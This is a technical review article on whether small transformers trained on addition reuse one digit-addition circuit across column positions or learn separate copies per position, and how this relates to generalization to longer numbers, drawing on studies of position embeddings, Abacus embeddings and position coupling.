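# Reuse of digit-addition circuits across positions in transformers, and generalization to longer numbers

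## Column addition, transformers and what reuse of a digit circuit means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Researchers often train small transformers only on addition, because it has a short exact rule, unlimited examples and answers that a computer can check. These models tend to do well on numbers of the same lengths as those in their training data and badly on longer ones. In one experiment from *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer fitted sums of 20-digit numbers but got none right when the numbers had 100 digits.

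People who add on paper can handle longer numbers because they repeat the same step in every column. This step, here called a digit routine, takes two digits and an incoming carry and produces an output digit and an outgoing carry. A transformer may have one shared routine, which the same parts of the network carry out at every column. Or it may have separate copies, learned independently for the units, the tens and so on, in which case it has no routine for a column it never saw in training. Length generalization, meaning correct answers on numbers longer than any in training, does not reliably show which of these a model has, because a model with a shared routine can fail on longer numbers and a model without one can succeed.

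### The column rule

A digit's significance is the column it belongs to (units, tens, hundreds), counted from the right. If a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry from the column to its right, then:

- output digit = (a + b + c) mod 10, the remainder after division by ten
- new carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

The sum 653 + 49 = 702, an example from Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, exercises every part of this rule.

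| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 and 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 and 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The rule is the same in every column. There are ten possible values of a, ten of b and two of c, so 200 cases cover every column of every sum of any length. A model with a separate copy of the rule for each column has to learn 900 cases for five-digit numbers, with 100 for the units column, which never receives a carry, and 200 for each of the other four.

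Two digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry, and two that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to exactly 9, the column produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. In 653 + 49, the units column produces a carry, the tens column (5 + 4) passes it on, and the carry stops at the hundreds column, where the 6 becomes 7. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which a single carry travels. In 999 + 1, the chain runs through the whole number.

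Because of carry chains, it matters which end of the answer a model writes first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about this. An algorithm that outputs the leading digit first needs access to all the digits of both numbers before writing anything, while one that starts from the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. In the running example, changing the 9 to a 6 makes the answer 699, so the hundreds digit depends on a digit in the units column.

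Lee and colleagues therefore trained models to write the answer backwards, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. Some researchers reverse the two operands as well. Lee and colleagues' model of about 10.6 million parameters levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy on three-digit sums in ordinary order, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it went from failure to perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Many experiments also use zero-padding, which adds zeros to the shorter number and the answer so that all sums of a given size have the same layout. With both changes, the example becomes 653 + 049 = 2070.

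### What a transformer does with a sum

A transformer works on tokens, and in most addition experiments each digit or sign is one token. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream.

A layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token it can reach and copies in a mixture of information from them. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's choice of which tokens to read from is separable from what it reads and writes. The MLP transforms the vector at each token without using any other token. Each of its neurons responds to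 a weighted combination of the numbers in that vector.

The model produces its answer by next-token prediction. Given "653 + 049 =", it outputs 2, appends it to the text and runs again to get the 0. A causal mask prevents the computation at each token from using later tokens.

A transformer uses the same weights at every token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the MLP as "applied to each position separately and identically". Identical inputs at two positions therefore give identical outputs, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. Attention heads also use the same weights at every position, so no part of the network is reserved by design for the tens column. A transformer can treat two columns differently only if their vectors differ in a way that correlates with the column, and that difference has to come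 from position information or from what the heads have fetched.

A transformer can learn a separate copy of the digit routine for each column, even though it applies the same weights at every token. For example, a neuron might respond only when its token carries both a certain digit and the position signal of the tens column. That neuron is present at every token but stays at zero at nearly all of them. With enough such neurons, the model can use a different set for each column.

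### Finding the digits and adding them

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into finding the right digits (addressing) and adding them together with the carry (the digit routine). They argue that addressing is the main obstacle on longer numbers, since the digit routine has only a finite set of inputs. Their error analysis fits this argument. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits and tested on 11 often added digits adjacent to the correct ones, so their digit routine may still have been working correctly.

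Cho and colleagues trace how a model computes the digit sum and the carry when it produces the 7 in 653 + 049 = 2070, where the answer, 0702, is written in reverse. To get the sum without a carry, the model needs the hundreds digits, 6 and 0. To get the carry, it needs three tokens from the tens column: the operand digits 5 and 4, and the answer digit 0 it has just written. Since 5 and 4 add up to 9, the answer digit can be 0 only if a carry from the units raised the total to 10. The tens column therefore carries 1 to the hundreds, and the 6 becomes a 7. In a one-layer, two-head model trained with position coupling, which gives digits of equal significance the same position number, Cho and colleagues found one attention pattern that matched the digit sum and another that matched the carry. Attention patterns show where information could come from but don't prove how the model uses it. The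 example does show that a model writing in reversed format doesn't need to store the carry separately, because it can work the carry out from the previous column.

A related task separates finding the operands from adding them more clearly. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, in which each operand was either a number or a variable whose value appeared earlier in the input. The attention heads looked up the values and the last MLP added them. When the researchers bypassed the attention routing and fed the MLP the vectors for two numbers directly, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. The same MLP did the addition whether the operands were given as numbers or as variables. These sums have a single column and no carry, so the result is not direct evidence of reuse across columns, but it makes it plausible that a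 transformer can learn one adding module and feed it operands located in different ways.

### Position information

Addressing depends on what the model knows about where tokens stand. The usual schemes are these:

- An absolute position embedding gives every token an integer, its position ID, and adds a vector for that ID to the token's own vector. The vectors can come from a fixed formula or from training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that the learned version has no vector for an unseen position.
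- A relative position embedding depends only on the distance between two tokens. As Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) put it in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, positions i and j get the same encoding as positions i + t and j + t, for any shift t.
- Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that a head compares, by an angle proportional to each token's position, so that the comparison depends on distance. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), the modern literature has settled on this scheme.
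- With no position encoding, the model gets order information only from the causal mask, since later tokens can draw on more predecessors than earlier ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a first layer can in principle recover absolute positions from this alone.

Adding more position vectors doesn't by itself solve the problem with learned absolute positions. The transformer in *Rational Transductors* had room for 5,000 positions, but training on short sums doesn't produce useful vectors for the distant ones. A common remedy is a random offset, which starts the position IDs at a random number during training so that short sums train high IDs too.

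How well relative position suits column addition depends on the format. In the example with everything reversed and padded, 356 + 940 = 2070, the model has to look back 3 tokens for the second number's digit and 7 tokens for the first number's digit in every column, so one addressing rule is enough. If the operands stay in ordinary order, as in 653 + 049 = 2070, the distances change from column to column. They are 1 and 5 for the units, 3 and 7 for the tens, and 5 and 9 for the hundreds.

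Even in the fully reversed format, the distances to the matching operand digits depend on the length of the numbers. To predict each digit of an n-digit sum, the model must attend back n and 2n + 1 tokens. A model trained on five-digit numbers has had to attend back at most 11 tokens, but a 20-digit sum requires 41. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid this by padding all numbers to one fixed width. At a width of 20, matching digits of the two operands are 21 positions apart regardless of the numbers' original length. Other methods line up the columns explicitly, including position coupling, Abacus embeddings (which number the digits within each operand) and index hints (marker characters in the text).

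### Three senses of reuse

A circuit is a set of heads, neurons and connections that carries out some task. The claim that a model reuses its digit circuit across positions could mean any of three things. Component reuse means the same heads and neurons are active at each column. Functional reuse means each column computes the same function of a, b and c, even if different parts do the computing. Column transfer means the routine works at columns not covered in training. A shared routine, in the full sense, requires both component and functional reuse.

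Researchers test such claims with learning curves for individual digits, longer sums and two kinds of intervention. Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with zero or an average. Patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. The claims predict different results, and it is useful to compare these with the results expected if the model had a separate copy of the circuit for each digit position.

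| Claim | Learning curves | Ablation | Patching | Longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component reuse | Columns improve together, apart from delays due to carries | Loss of one component harms the same sub-task in every column | If the function is also shared, an activation moved to another column has the same effect there | No prediction |
| Functional reuse | No prediction about timing; trained columns end up equally correct | No prediction about which components matter | Equal digits and carry give equal outputs, but activations may not be interchangeable | No prediction |
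| Column transfer | An untrained column improves while others train | No prediction by itself | A patched-in carry changes the output of an untrained column correctly | Correct digits in new columns, if addressing works |
| Separate copies | Each column can improve on its own schedule | Loss of one component harms one column | Activations need not work in another column | Failure in any column without a trained copy |

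Several of these tests are easy to misread. Staggered learning curves, for example, could come from separate copies of a digit circuit or from one shared routine, since a shared routine gives wrong answers for as long as the carries it receives are wrong. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, interpret their staggered curves as evidence that a model learns each answer digit semi-independently. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports slower learning for the higher digits of five-digit sums and attributes it to the carries from lower digits.

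Switching off one head at all tokens gives more evidence about reuse than switching off all the heads at one token. When Quirke and Barez switched off all the heads at one token, mostly one answer digit went wrong. Any transformer that computes each answer digit at its own token would show this, whether or not the digits share a routine. When they switched off one of their model's three heads at all tokens, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. That head evidently did the basic digit addition, but calling it shared would require measuring the damage in each column.

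Whether two columns use "the same component" also depends on the size of the components being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much of the circuit for a single example belonged to the common circuit for its task, across six tasks that included addition. The median was 88.6% under one of their methods when the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. They compared examples, not columns, but component size matters for columns too. An MLP block runs at every token, so finding the same block at work in two columns is little evidence of reuse.

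Automated circuit searches can hide whether a model reuses a circuit across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) notes that such searches commonly add up a component's importance over all positions, then include it at every position or at none. This assumes that the same circuit operates at every position instead of testing it. The opposite mistake is to infer from two different circuits that they perform different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 circuits for a copying task, extracted from five language models using common and rare words as input. The circuits differed in structure, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. They didn't test differences between token positions, so their result is a warning about method and doesn't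 settle the case of addition.

Lee and colleagues ran a small-scale version of the column-transfer test. They removed the digit 5 from one column of the training data and left it in the others. For a model that writes the answer's digits in reverse order, accuracy on sums with a 5 in the affected column was 66% for the units, 94.2% for the tens and 85.45% for the hundreds, compared with at least 99.9% when no digit was removed. The model handled many sums with the missing digit, but fewer than a fully shared routine should allow. It is also hard to tell whether this ability came from the other columns, since a separate copy of the routine for the units might have interpolated from examples with 4 and 6.

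Most studies report exact-match accuracy, the share of sums in which every output digit is right. This can fall as sums get longer even if accuracy on each digit stays the same. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, will get all 101 digits of a padded 100-digit sum right only about 36% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that over 90% of their models' errors on 100-digit sums were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers.

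### How reuse and length generalization come apart

Imagine two models, A and B, both trained on numbers of up to five digits.

Model A reuses one digit-addition circuit across columns but does not generalize to longer numbers. The same group of neurons adds the digits in all five columns used in training, and the attention heads find those digits using learned absolute position vectors. Suppose the model is given 400,653 + 200,049 in a layout that keeps the first five columns where they were in training. The sixth column has untrained position vectors, and there the heads retrieve the two zeros from the fifth column again. The neurons correctly add 0 and 0, and the model answers 000,702 instead of 600,702.

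In Model B, digits of equal significance share a position ID, and a random offset during training spreads the columns of many short sums across every ID from 1 to 99. The model has a separate group of neurons for each ID, and each group has learned the whole column rule from the short sums that landed on its ID. Model B can add 50-digit numbers correctly, ten times its training length, because every column lands on an ID with a trained group and neighbouring groups have been trained to pass carries to each other. It therefore generalizes to longer numbers without a shared routine. This solution is wasteful and training might never arrive at it, but accuracy on long sums can't rule it out. Ablation could, because removing the neurons for ID 40 would cause errors in B only in a column that lands on 40, whereas removing A's one group would damage every column A can add.

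## The case for separate copies at each position

Training does not reward an adding transformer for using the same digit routine in every column. If the training data include enough examples for each column, separate copies add as accurately as a shared routine. Absolute position embeddings may even favour separate copies. They add a different vector at each position, so a 7 in the tens column and a 7 in the hundreds column enter the network as different inputs, and the network has to learn from examples that both mean 7.

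At least some models with absolute positions behave as we would expect if they had a separate copy of the addition circuit at each position. They fail at the first untrained column, their columns improve at different times, and examples from other columns don't fully make up for a gap in one column's training data.

### Encoders trained on five-digit numbers

The claim goes back to Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, who argued that with absolute positions "the rules of addition must be learned separately for every position".

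The models were encoders, which have no causal mask and output all the digits of the answer at once. Some were standard transformers and others were universal transformers, which apply the same layer several times. All were trained on numbers of up to five digits and reached 100% accuracy on sums of those lengths. The table gives their exact-match accuracy on longer numbers, along with results from two variants of the task.

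| Task and position embedding | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, absolute (best model) | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, relative (standard transformer, 6 layers) | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| Addition, relative (universal transformer, 10 layers) | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 18.2% |
| Addition without carries, absolute | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition without carries, relative | 97.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 78.1% |
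| Addition modulo 100, absolute | 99.5% | 73.3% | 43.4% | 21.3% |
| Addition modulo 1000, absolute | 90.8% | 79.3% | 51.8% | 14.1% |

Relative position embeddings didn't guarantee generalization to longer numbers. A smaller universal transformer with another kind of relative embedding reached 99.7% accuracy at six digits, but only 22.5% at ten and 0% at 15. Standard transformers also needed vectors of at least 512 numbers to generalize to longer sums.

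The relative models' mistakes on long sums were mostly small. Jelassi and colleagues trained a universal transformer on only five-digit numbers, and it got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Its wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, most often the first or second from the left. Almost all of its failures were on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row, though further carries made little difference. The model therefore had a routine that worked in most columns of these longer sums.

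The layout of the sums complicates the comparison with absolute positions. Jelassi and colleagues aligned numbers on the left and padded them on the right, so the first position always held the leading digit, whatever its place value. About 90% of the numbers below 100,000 have five digits, so the fifth position usually held the units digit in training. In a six-digit number, it holds the tens digit, which can receive a carry. A copy that had learned to add units would then give wrong answers at the fifth position, even though that position was used in training.

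### Removing the carries and fixing the answer's length

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether carries caused the failure by training models to add each column separately and drop the carries, so that 99 and 35 give 24. The model with absolute position embeddings still failed on longer numbers, but it almost always got the five leftmost digits right, which were in the same positions that had held digits in training.

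Separate copies would produce this result, but a shared routine could too. Without carries, the training answers never had more than five digits, so every place from the sixth onward held padding. An absolute model can learn to write padding there regardless of the operands, even if a shared routine handles the first five places. A relative model has no direct signal for "sixth place", so it is more likely to learn to write padding wherever the operands have padding, which also works for longer numbers.

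Addition modulo 100 keeps only the last two digits of the sum, so the answer never exceeds two digits, however long the operands are. On this task the absolute model did generalize to longer numbers, though its accuracy fell from 99.5% at six digits to 21.3% at 20. Jelassi and colleagues concluded that the changing length of the answer was an important cause of the failure in ordinary addition.

That explanation differs from the claim about separate rules, and the modular result rules out one kind of copy. In a left-aligned ten-digit number, the last two digits are in the ninth and tenth places, where the training numbers had only padding. The model still answered 73.3% of these sums correctly, compared with about 1% by guessing. Copies tied to the operands' places could not have done this, but copies tied to the answer's places could have, because the two answer digits were still at trained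 places.

### What an absolute-position model computes on longer numbers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, derived the function that an absolute-position model should learn. They put zeros in front of shorter numbers, which keeps each column at a fixed place, and had the model write the answer in reverse. Suppose the longer operand in every training sum has exactly four digits. Their argument then goes column by column:

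- From the units to the thousands, the training data cover the digits and carries, so the model learns the column rule.
- In the ten-thousands, both operand digits are always 0 and the correct output is the incoming carry. The model learns to output this carry and ignore the operands.
- In all higher columns the correct output is always 0, so the model learns to write 0.

A model trained on n-digit numbers therefore learns (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ), meaning it cuts both numbers down to their last n digits and adds the results. Given 91,234 + 15,678, a model trained on four-digit numbers should add 1,234 and 5,678 and answer 6,912 instead of 106,912.

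The experiments matched this closely. A six-layer model trained on four-digit numbers got 0% of sums with five to nine digits right, but its answers matched the formula 100% of the time. The theory also predicts how often a model will be right by luck. In addition modulo 150, cutting the numbers to four digits removes a multiple of 10,000 from their sum. The answer is still correct if that multiple is divisible by 150, which is true one time in three. Measured accuracy on longer numbers was between 32.3% and 33.7%.

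However, the model could fit the training data without learning this function. The ordinary column rule also outputs the carry when both digits are 0, so it fits the same training sums. Experiments were needed to find out which function the model learns. We also can't tell from the formula whether the model has separate copies. A model with one shared routine would give the same answers if its attention heads had never learned to fetch digits from the fifth column, because it would add 0, 0 and the carry there, much like the imagined Model A in the previous section.

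Gaps in the training data are a better test. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, both operands always had exactly four digits, so neither ever had a 0 in the thousands column. The model got 100% on sums of one-, two- and four-digit numbers but only 72.6% on sums of three-digit numbers. About half of three-digit sums carry into the thousands, while one- and two-digit sums never do, so the errors probably occurred when the model had to write that carry. A fully shared routine should have handled it, because the model had seen many examples of 0 + 0 with an incoming carry in the lower columns.

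Xu and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which both leading digits in training are always 6 or more. Every training sum produces a carry out of the leading column, and the model puts a 1 in front of shorter sums too. Lee and colleagues also found incomplete transfer between columns in their experiment with a missing 5. These results are evidence against a fully shared routine in such models. However, a 0 with the thousands' position vector is a new input, and it might have disrupted the addressing instead.

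Xu and colleagues derive that a model with relative positions, trained on n-digit sums, fails on fewer than 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹ longer sums, or 0.01% when n is five. They cite Jelassi and colleagues' results as support, but even the best of those models got 43% of 20-digit sums wrong. The derivation assumes that the model handles every column identically, which the trained models evidently did not do despite having relative positions.

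### Failure at columns that did have training

Sabbaghi and colleagues also kept digits of equal significance at the same place, using encoders and a fixed width of 20. The accuracy of their model with absolute positions still dropped sharply between five and six digits, while with relative positions it declined gradually over much longer sums. So left alignment can't be the only reason for the contrast Jelassi and colleagues found.

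Sabbaghi and colleagues then trained the model with absolute position encodings on sums at every place by adding zeros to the right of short numbers, so that 12 + 39 could also appear as 12,000 + 39,000. The model got more than 99.9% of these sums right, but it still failed on long numbers that weren't padded with zeros. Most of its errors on ten-digit sums were in the units digit, even though it did well on single-digit sums.

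The model had therefore learned to add units, so the lack of a trained copy can't explain those errors. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute them to a spurious correlation. In training, whenever a number had digits in the highest places, its units were zeros added by the shift. The model could rely on this pattern, which no longer held in a full ten-digit number. Separate copies might still be present, but training every column was not enough to make them work together on long sums.

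Absolute and relative positions also differ on a task without addition. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a single attention head had to copy the token a fixed distance back. Its accuracy fell almost to chance at the first unseen length with learned absolute positions, but stayed near-perfect well beyond the training lengths with rotary encoding. Failure to locate the right token can therefore be enough to cause the collapse that Jelassi and colleagues attributed to separate rules.

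### Digit-specific streams that use the same heads

Quirke and Barez examined the internals of a trained one-layer decoder with three attention heads, which outputs the leading digit of the answer first. They describe its work as a set of "digit-specific streams", partly because the loss fell at a different pace for each answer digit. The model learned the leading digit, which can only be 0 or 1, much faster than the others.

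The attention pattern looks like two staircases, one for each operand. Starting at the equals sign, each head reads a pair of matching digits, then moves one column to the right at the next token. The heads are offset by one column, so at each step the model has information from three neighbouring columns. According to Quirke and Barez, it works out the thousands digit of the answer as follows:

1. One head finds the sum of the two thousands digits modulo 10, which has ten possible values.
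2. Another reads the hundreds digits and finds whether they add up to at least 10, to exactly 9 or to less, which gives three possibilities.
3. The remaining head finds whether the tens digits add up to at least 10, which gives two.
4. The MLP looks up the right output for the combination, out of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60.

Quirke and Barez did not test the last step experimentally. The procedure explains why the model was unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000. The carry starts in the units digits, which the heads don't attend to when the model computes the thousands digit.

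Quirke and Barez report that the model uses different procedures for the first two answer digits, the middle digits and the last two. The procedure for the last two digits is a simpler version of the one for the middle digits, since the tens have only one column to their right and the units have none. For the first two digits, the model does extra work at the equals sign, which they could not fully explain.

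All the middle digits of the answer use the same three heads, and in a model for 15-digit numbers there are 12 such digits. A stream is therefore what the model does at one token, and it need not have its own parts. The heads divide the work by sub-task, such as adding digits or detecting carries, as Cho and colleagues also note.

Quirke and Barez found more direct evidence in a second model that they trained from a different random start. They switched off each head at one token at a time and recorded which answer digit became less accurate. One head mattered for all six answer digits, another for all but the units, and the third for all but the units and tens. We would expect this pattern if each head does one sub-task in every column that needs it, because the units receive no carry and the carry into the tens depends only on the units column.

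The MLP could still contain a separate copy for each position. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorised the 60 combinations "for each digit". For the 12 middle digits of a 15-digit sum, that would mean 720 entries if each digit had its own table, or 60 if they all shared one. The MLP as a whole mattered for every answer digit, but it would in either case, so telling the two apart would require experiments on single neurons.

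### What staggered learning curves can show

Jelassi and colleagues plotted training accuracy for each digit of the answer. With absolute position encodings, the digits seemed to improve independently. With relative position encodings, the first and last digits improved first, and then all the others improved together. Jelassi and colleagues suggested that the models with relative encodings might have learned one algorithm for all positions.

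Differences in difficulty could also cause staggered curves. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a clear case in a model trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model first learned the outermost digits of the product, each of which depends directly on one pair of input digits. The middle digits, which depend on up to four pairs and the largest carries, were learned last. This order was the same across training runs.

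The columns of an addition sum differ less. The units never receive a carry, and the leading digit often has only two possible values. If the operands' digits are random, a carry enters the tens in 45% of sums, the hundreds in 49.5% and the thousands in 49.95%. Carry frequency can therefore explain why the units stand apart, but not much staggering among the other columns. Jelassi and colleagues' models with relative position embeddings fit this well, since only the two ends of the answer stood apart. Their models with absolute position embeddings don't, so separate copies remain a possible explanation.

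Carry chains can't easily explain the rest of the staggering. The carry into the tens digit depends only on the units, so it is simpler than the carry into the hundreds or thousands. Yet in Quirke and Barez's five-digit model, the final loss was 0.046 for the tens, 0.008 for the hundreds and 0.003 for the thousands. The order in which digits are learned also varies between models. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, the units came first, whereas Xu and colleagues' absolute-position models learned the higher digits first. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a model learned the final carry of four-digit sums before the other digits, even though it wrote the answer in reverse and produced that carry last.

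In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) mostly trained models to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, whichever order they wrote the digits in. Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because training picks up the easiest correlations first, an explanation that does not depend on separate copies. A single hundreds digit in the input gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer, but no single input digit gives any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit.

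Information about the carry out of a column can help a model narrow down that column's output digit. In the units column of a sum of two numbers, if one digit is 1 and the other is unknown, all ten output digits are equally likely. But if the column also produces a carry, the other digit must be 9 and the output must be 0. Learning about carries in the higher columns can therefore make the lower columns easier to learn.

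Zhao and colleagues tested whether the digits are learned independently by replacing the thousands digit of the training answers with a random one. The model then did no better than chance on the hundreds, tens and units. The same thing happened when they kept the correct answers but did not train the model on the thousands digit. Randomizing the units did not stop it from learning the higher digits. The digits in these models were therefore not learned independently, even though their learning curves were staggered.

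Zhao and colleagues measured errors but did not examine the circuits behind them, so their results don't establish that the columns share a routine. Each column could have its own copy, which the model can learn only once it has information about the carry into the next column.

Their results weaken the link between staggered curves and absolute positions. When they repeated the experiment with rotary encoding and another relative scheme, both models still learned the thousands, hundreds and tens one after another. Neither learned the units, even after more than two million training steps. These models were decoders adding four numbers, while Jelassi and colleagues used encoders, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. But Jelassi and colleagues' relative models also learned multiplication roughly one digit at a time, until the researchers added a few long examples to the training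 data. Staggered curves can therefore appear with either kind of position embedding, so on their own they are weak evidence that a model has a separate copy of the addition circuit for each column.

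## The case for one shared routine once digits are aligned

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) started from a hypothesis much like that of Zhou and colleagues, that transformers have more trouble representing a digit's place value than adding. If so, aligning the columns should be enough for one shared routine to work on longer numbers. Cho and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method. Both groups used position IDs to align the digits, trained models on short sums and tested them on long ones.

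Their models added numbers more than six times as long as any in training. This is strong evidence that finding the digits was a large part of the difficulty, but weaker evidence that the models use one shared routine. Both methods also train every position ID, so the models could have learned separate copies of the routine, like those of the imagined Model B.

### Numbering 653 + 49 with Abacus embeddings

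McLeish and colleagues write both operands and the answer with the units first, without padding them with zeros, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356 + 94 = 207. Abacus embeddings then number the digits within each number from its first digit. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 get ID 1, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 get ID 2, and the hundreds digits 6 and 7 get ID 3. The plus and equals signs get 0. The model learns one vector for each ID, so digits of equal significance receive the same vector. This only works because the numbers are reversed; in ordinary order, counting from the left would pair the 6 of 653 with the 4 of 49.

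During training, McLeish and colleagues start numbering the digits of each number at a random offset between 1 and k, where k is 100 by default. If the offset is 41, the digits of 356 get 41, 42 and 43, and those of 94 get 41 and 42. All numbers in a training batch share one offset, which keeps the columns lined up. At test time the numbering always starts from 1.

The choice of k limits how long a sum the model can handle. Two 20-digit numbers can have a 21-digit sum, so with k = 101 the highest ID that is trained is 121. A sum of two 120-digit numbers needs exactly 121 IDs. Five models that McLeish and colleagues trained with these settings stayed at 95% accuracy or better up to 120 digits. Models with smaller values of k failed at shorter lengths. With values up to 175, the longest extrapolation was 6.8 times the training length, from 30 digits to 204.

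The models performed worse on the very highest IDs. With k = 175 and training numbers of up to 40 digits, ID 214 comes up only when the offset and the number's length are both near their maximum. McLeish and colleagues expected longer training to fix this, but they had limited each run to 24 hours on one graphics card.

### Numbering the same sum with position coupling

Cho and colleagues use the padded format with only the answer reversed, as in 653 + 049 = 2070. In training, they start the position IDs at a random value. If that value is 6, the digits of each operand get 6, 7 and 8 from left to right. The answer is reversed, so its digits get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The 5 goes to the extra leading digit, which is 0 here but would be 1 if the hundreds produced a carry.

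| Tokens | Abacus at test | Abacus in training, offset 41 | Position coupling, starting from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digits | 1 | 41 | 8 |
| Tens digits | 2 | 42 | 7 |
| Hundreds digits | 3 | 43 | 6 |
| Extra leading digit of the answer | Absent in this sum | Absent in this sum | 5 |
| Plus and equals signs | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The two signs get 9 because each stands next to a units digit with ID 8. Cho and colleagues treat the plus sign as the end of the first operand. Treating it as the start of the second would have given it a 5, the same ID as the answer's leading digit, which is unrelated to the plus sign. The marker at each end of the sum gets 0.

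With the equals sign numbered this way, the operand digits the model needs at each step always have an ID one lower than the token it is reading, however long the numbers are. When it reads the equals sign (ID 9), it has to write the digit with ID 8, and when it reads that digit, it has to write the one with ID 7. With Abacus embeddings, the equals sign has ID 0 whatever the offset, so during training the model needs some other way to find the units digits before a regular pattern can begin.

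Neither position coupling nor Abacus embeddings needs extra tokens to mark the columns. Index hints write the same information into the text, which doubles its length, and Cho and colleagues estimate that this can take up to four times the training time and memory. Position coupling does need some zeros as padding, which can be added only once the length of the longer operand is known. Abacus embeddings need every digit to be a separate token and every number to be reversed, and McLeish and colleagues say simple text-processing rules can do this.

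### Results on long sums

| | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 653 + 49 as the model sees it | 356 + 94 = 207 | 653 + 049 = 2070 |
| Layers in the main model | 16 | 1 |
| Longest numbers in training | 20 digits | 30 digits |
| Main result | Up to 99% at 100 digits | Above 95% up to 200 digits |
| How the runs are combined | Mean of 3 | Median of 8 |
| Longest reach, with other settings | 204 digits, after training on 30 | 500 digits, after training on 160 |

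The 99% accuracy with Abacus embeddings is partly due to the architecture. With an ordinary stack of layers, accuracy averaged 92.9% on sums longer than those in training, with operands of up to 100 digits. It rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues fed the input in again at later layers and applied some layers more than once. They tested every combination of operand lengths, whereas the main results for position coupling come from operands of equal length.

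The 200-digit limit for position coupling comes from the experiment's design, because Cho and colleagues set the highest position ID so that 200 digits was the longest length they could test. The reported result also looks somewhat better than a typical run, for two reasons. It is a median of eight runs, which can stay high even if three of them fail completely. Cho and colleagues also selected the version of the model from each run that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so those sums influenced which version was tested, although the model never trained on them.

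Position coupling also works with rotary encoding, which has no learned vector for each ID. Cho and colleagues trained 12-layer models on numbers of up to 40 digits. With ordinary rotary encoding, the model failed on anything longer. When the rotations followed the coupled IDs, it generalized much better, up to 100 digits. They also multiplied the rotation angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5 during training, to prepare the model for larger angles.

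The rotary result is better evidence for a shared routine than the main result. Rotary encoding affects only which tokens the heads attend to, so it adds no information to the vectors that the MLP could use to distinguish a digit in column 12 from one in column 80. The model could still infer a column's number from the causal mask, so separate copies of the routine for different columns remain possible, but they would be harder to learn.

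### A test of alignment alone

Success on long sums doesn't by itself show that aligning digits is harder than adding them. To test alignment separately, McLeish and colleagues used a task with no carries and almost nothing to compute. The input is two strings of digits, all zeros except for a single 1. The model has to write a string as long as the longer input, with the 1 in its original position. For example, 001 and 00000 give 00100.

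Models trained on strings of up to 20 symbols handled longer strings better with Abacus embeddings than with no position encoding or with FIRE, a learned relative scheme that was previously the best on addition. This supports the idea that Abacus embeddings help with alignment. But accuracy was lower than on addition, which also requires alignment. Most of the wrong outputs had one zero too many or too few, and McLeish and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble writing the same token many times in a row. That difficulty is separate from alignment, so the results don't show how hard alignment is compared with adding.

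### The effects of format and depth

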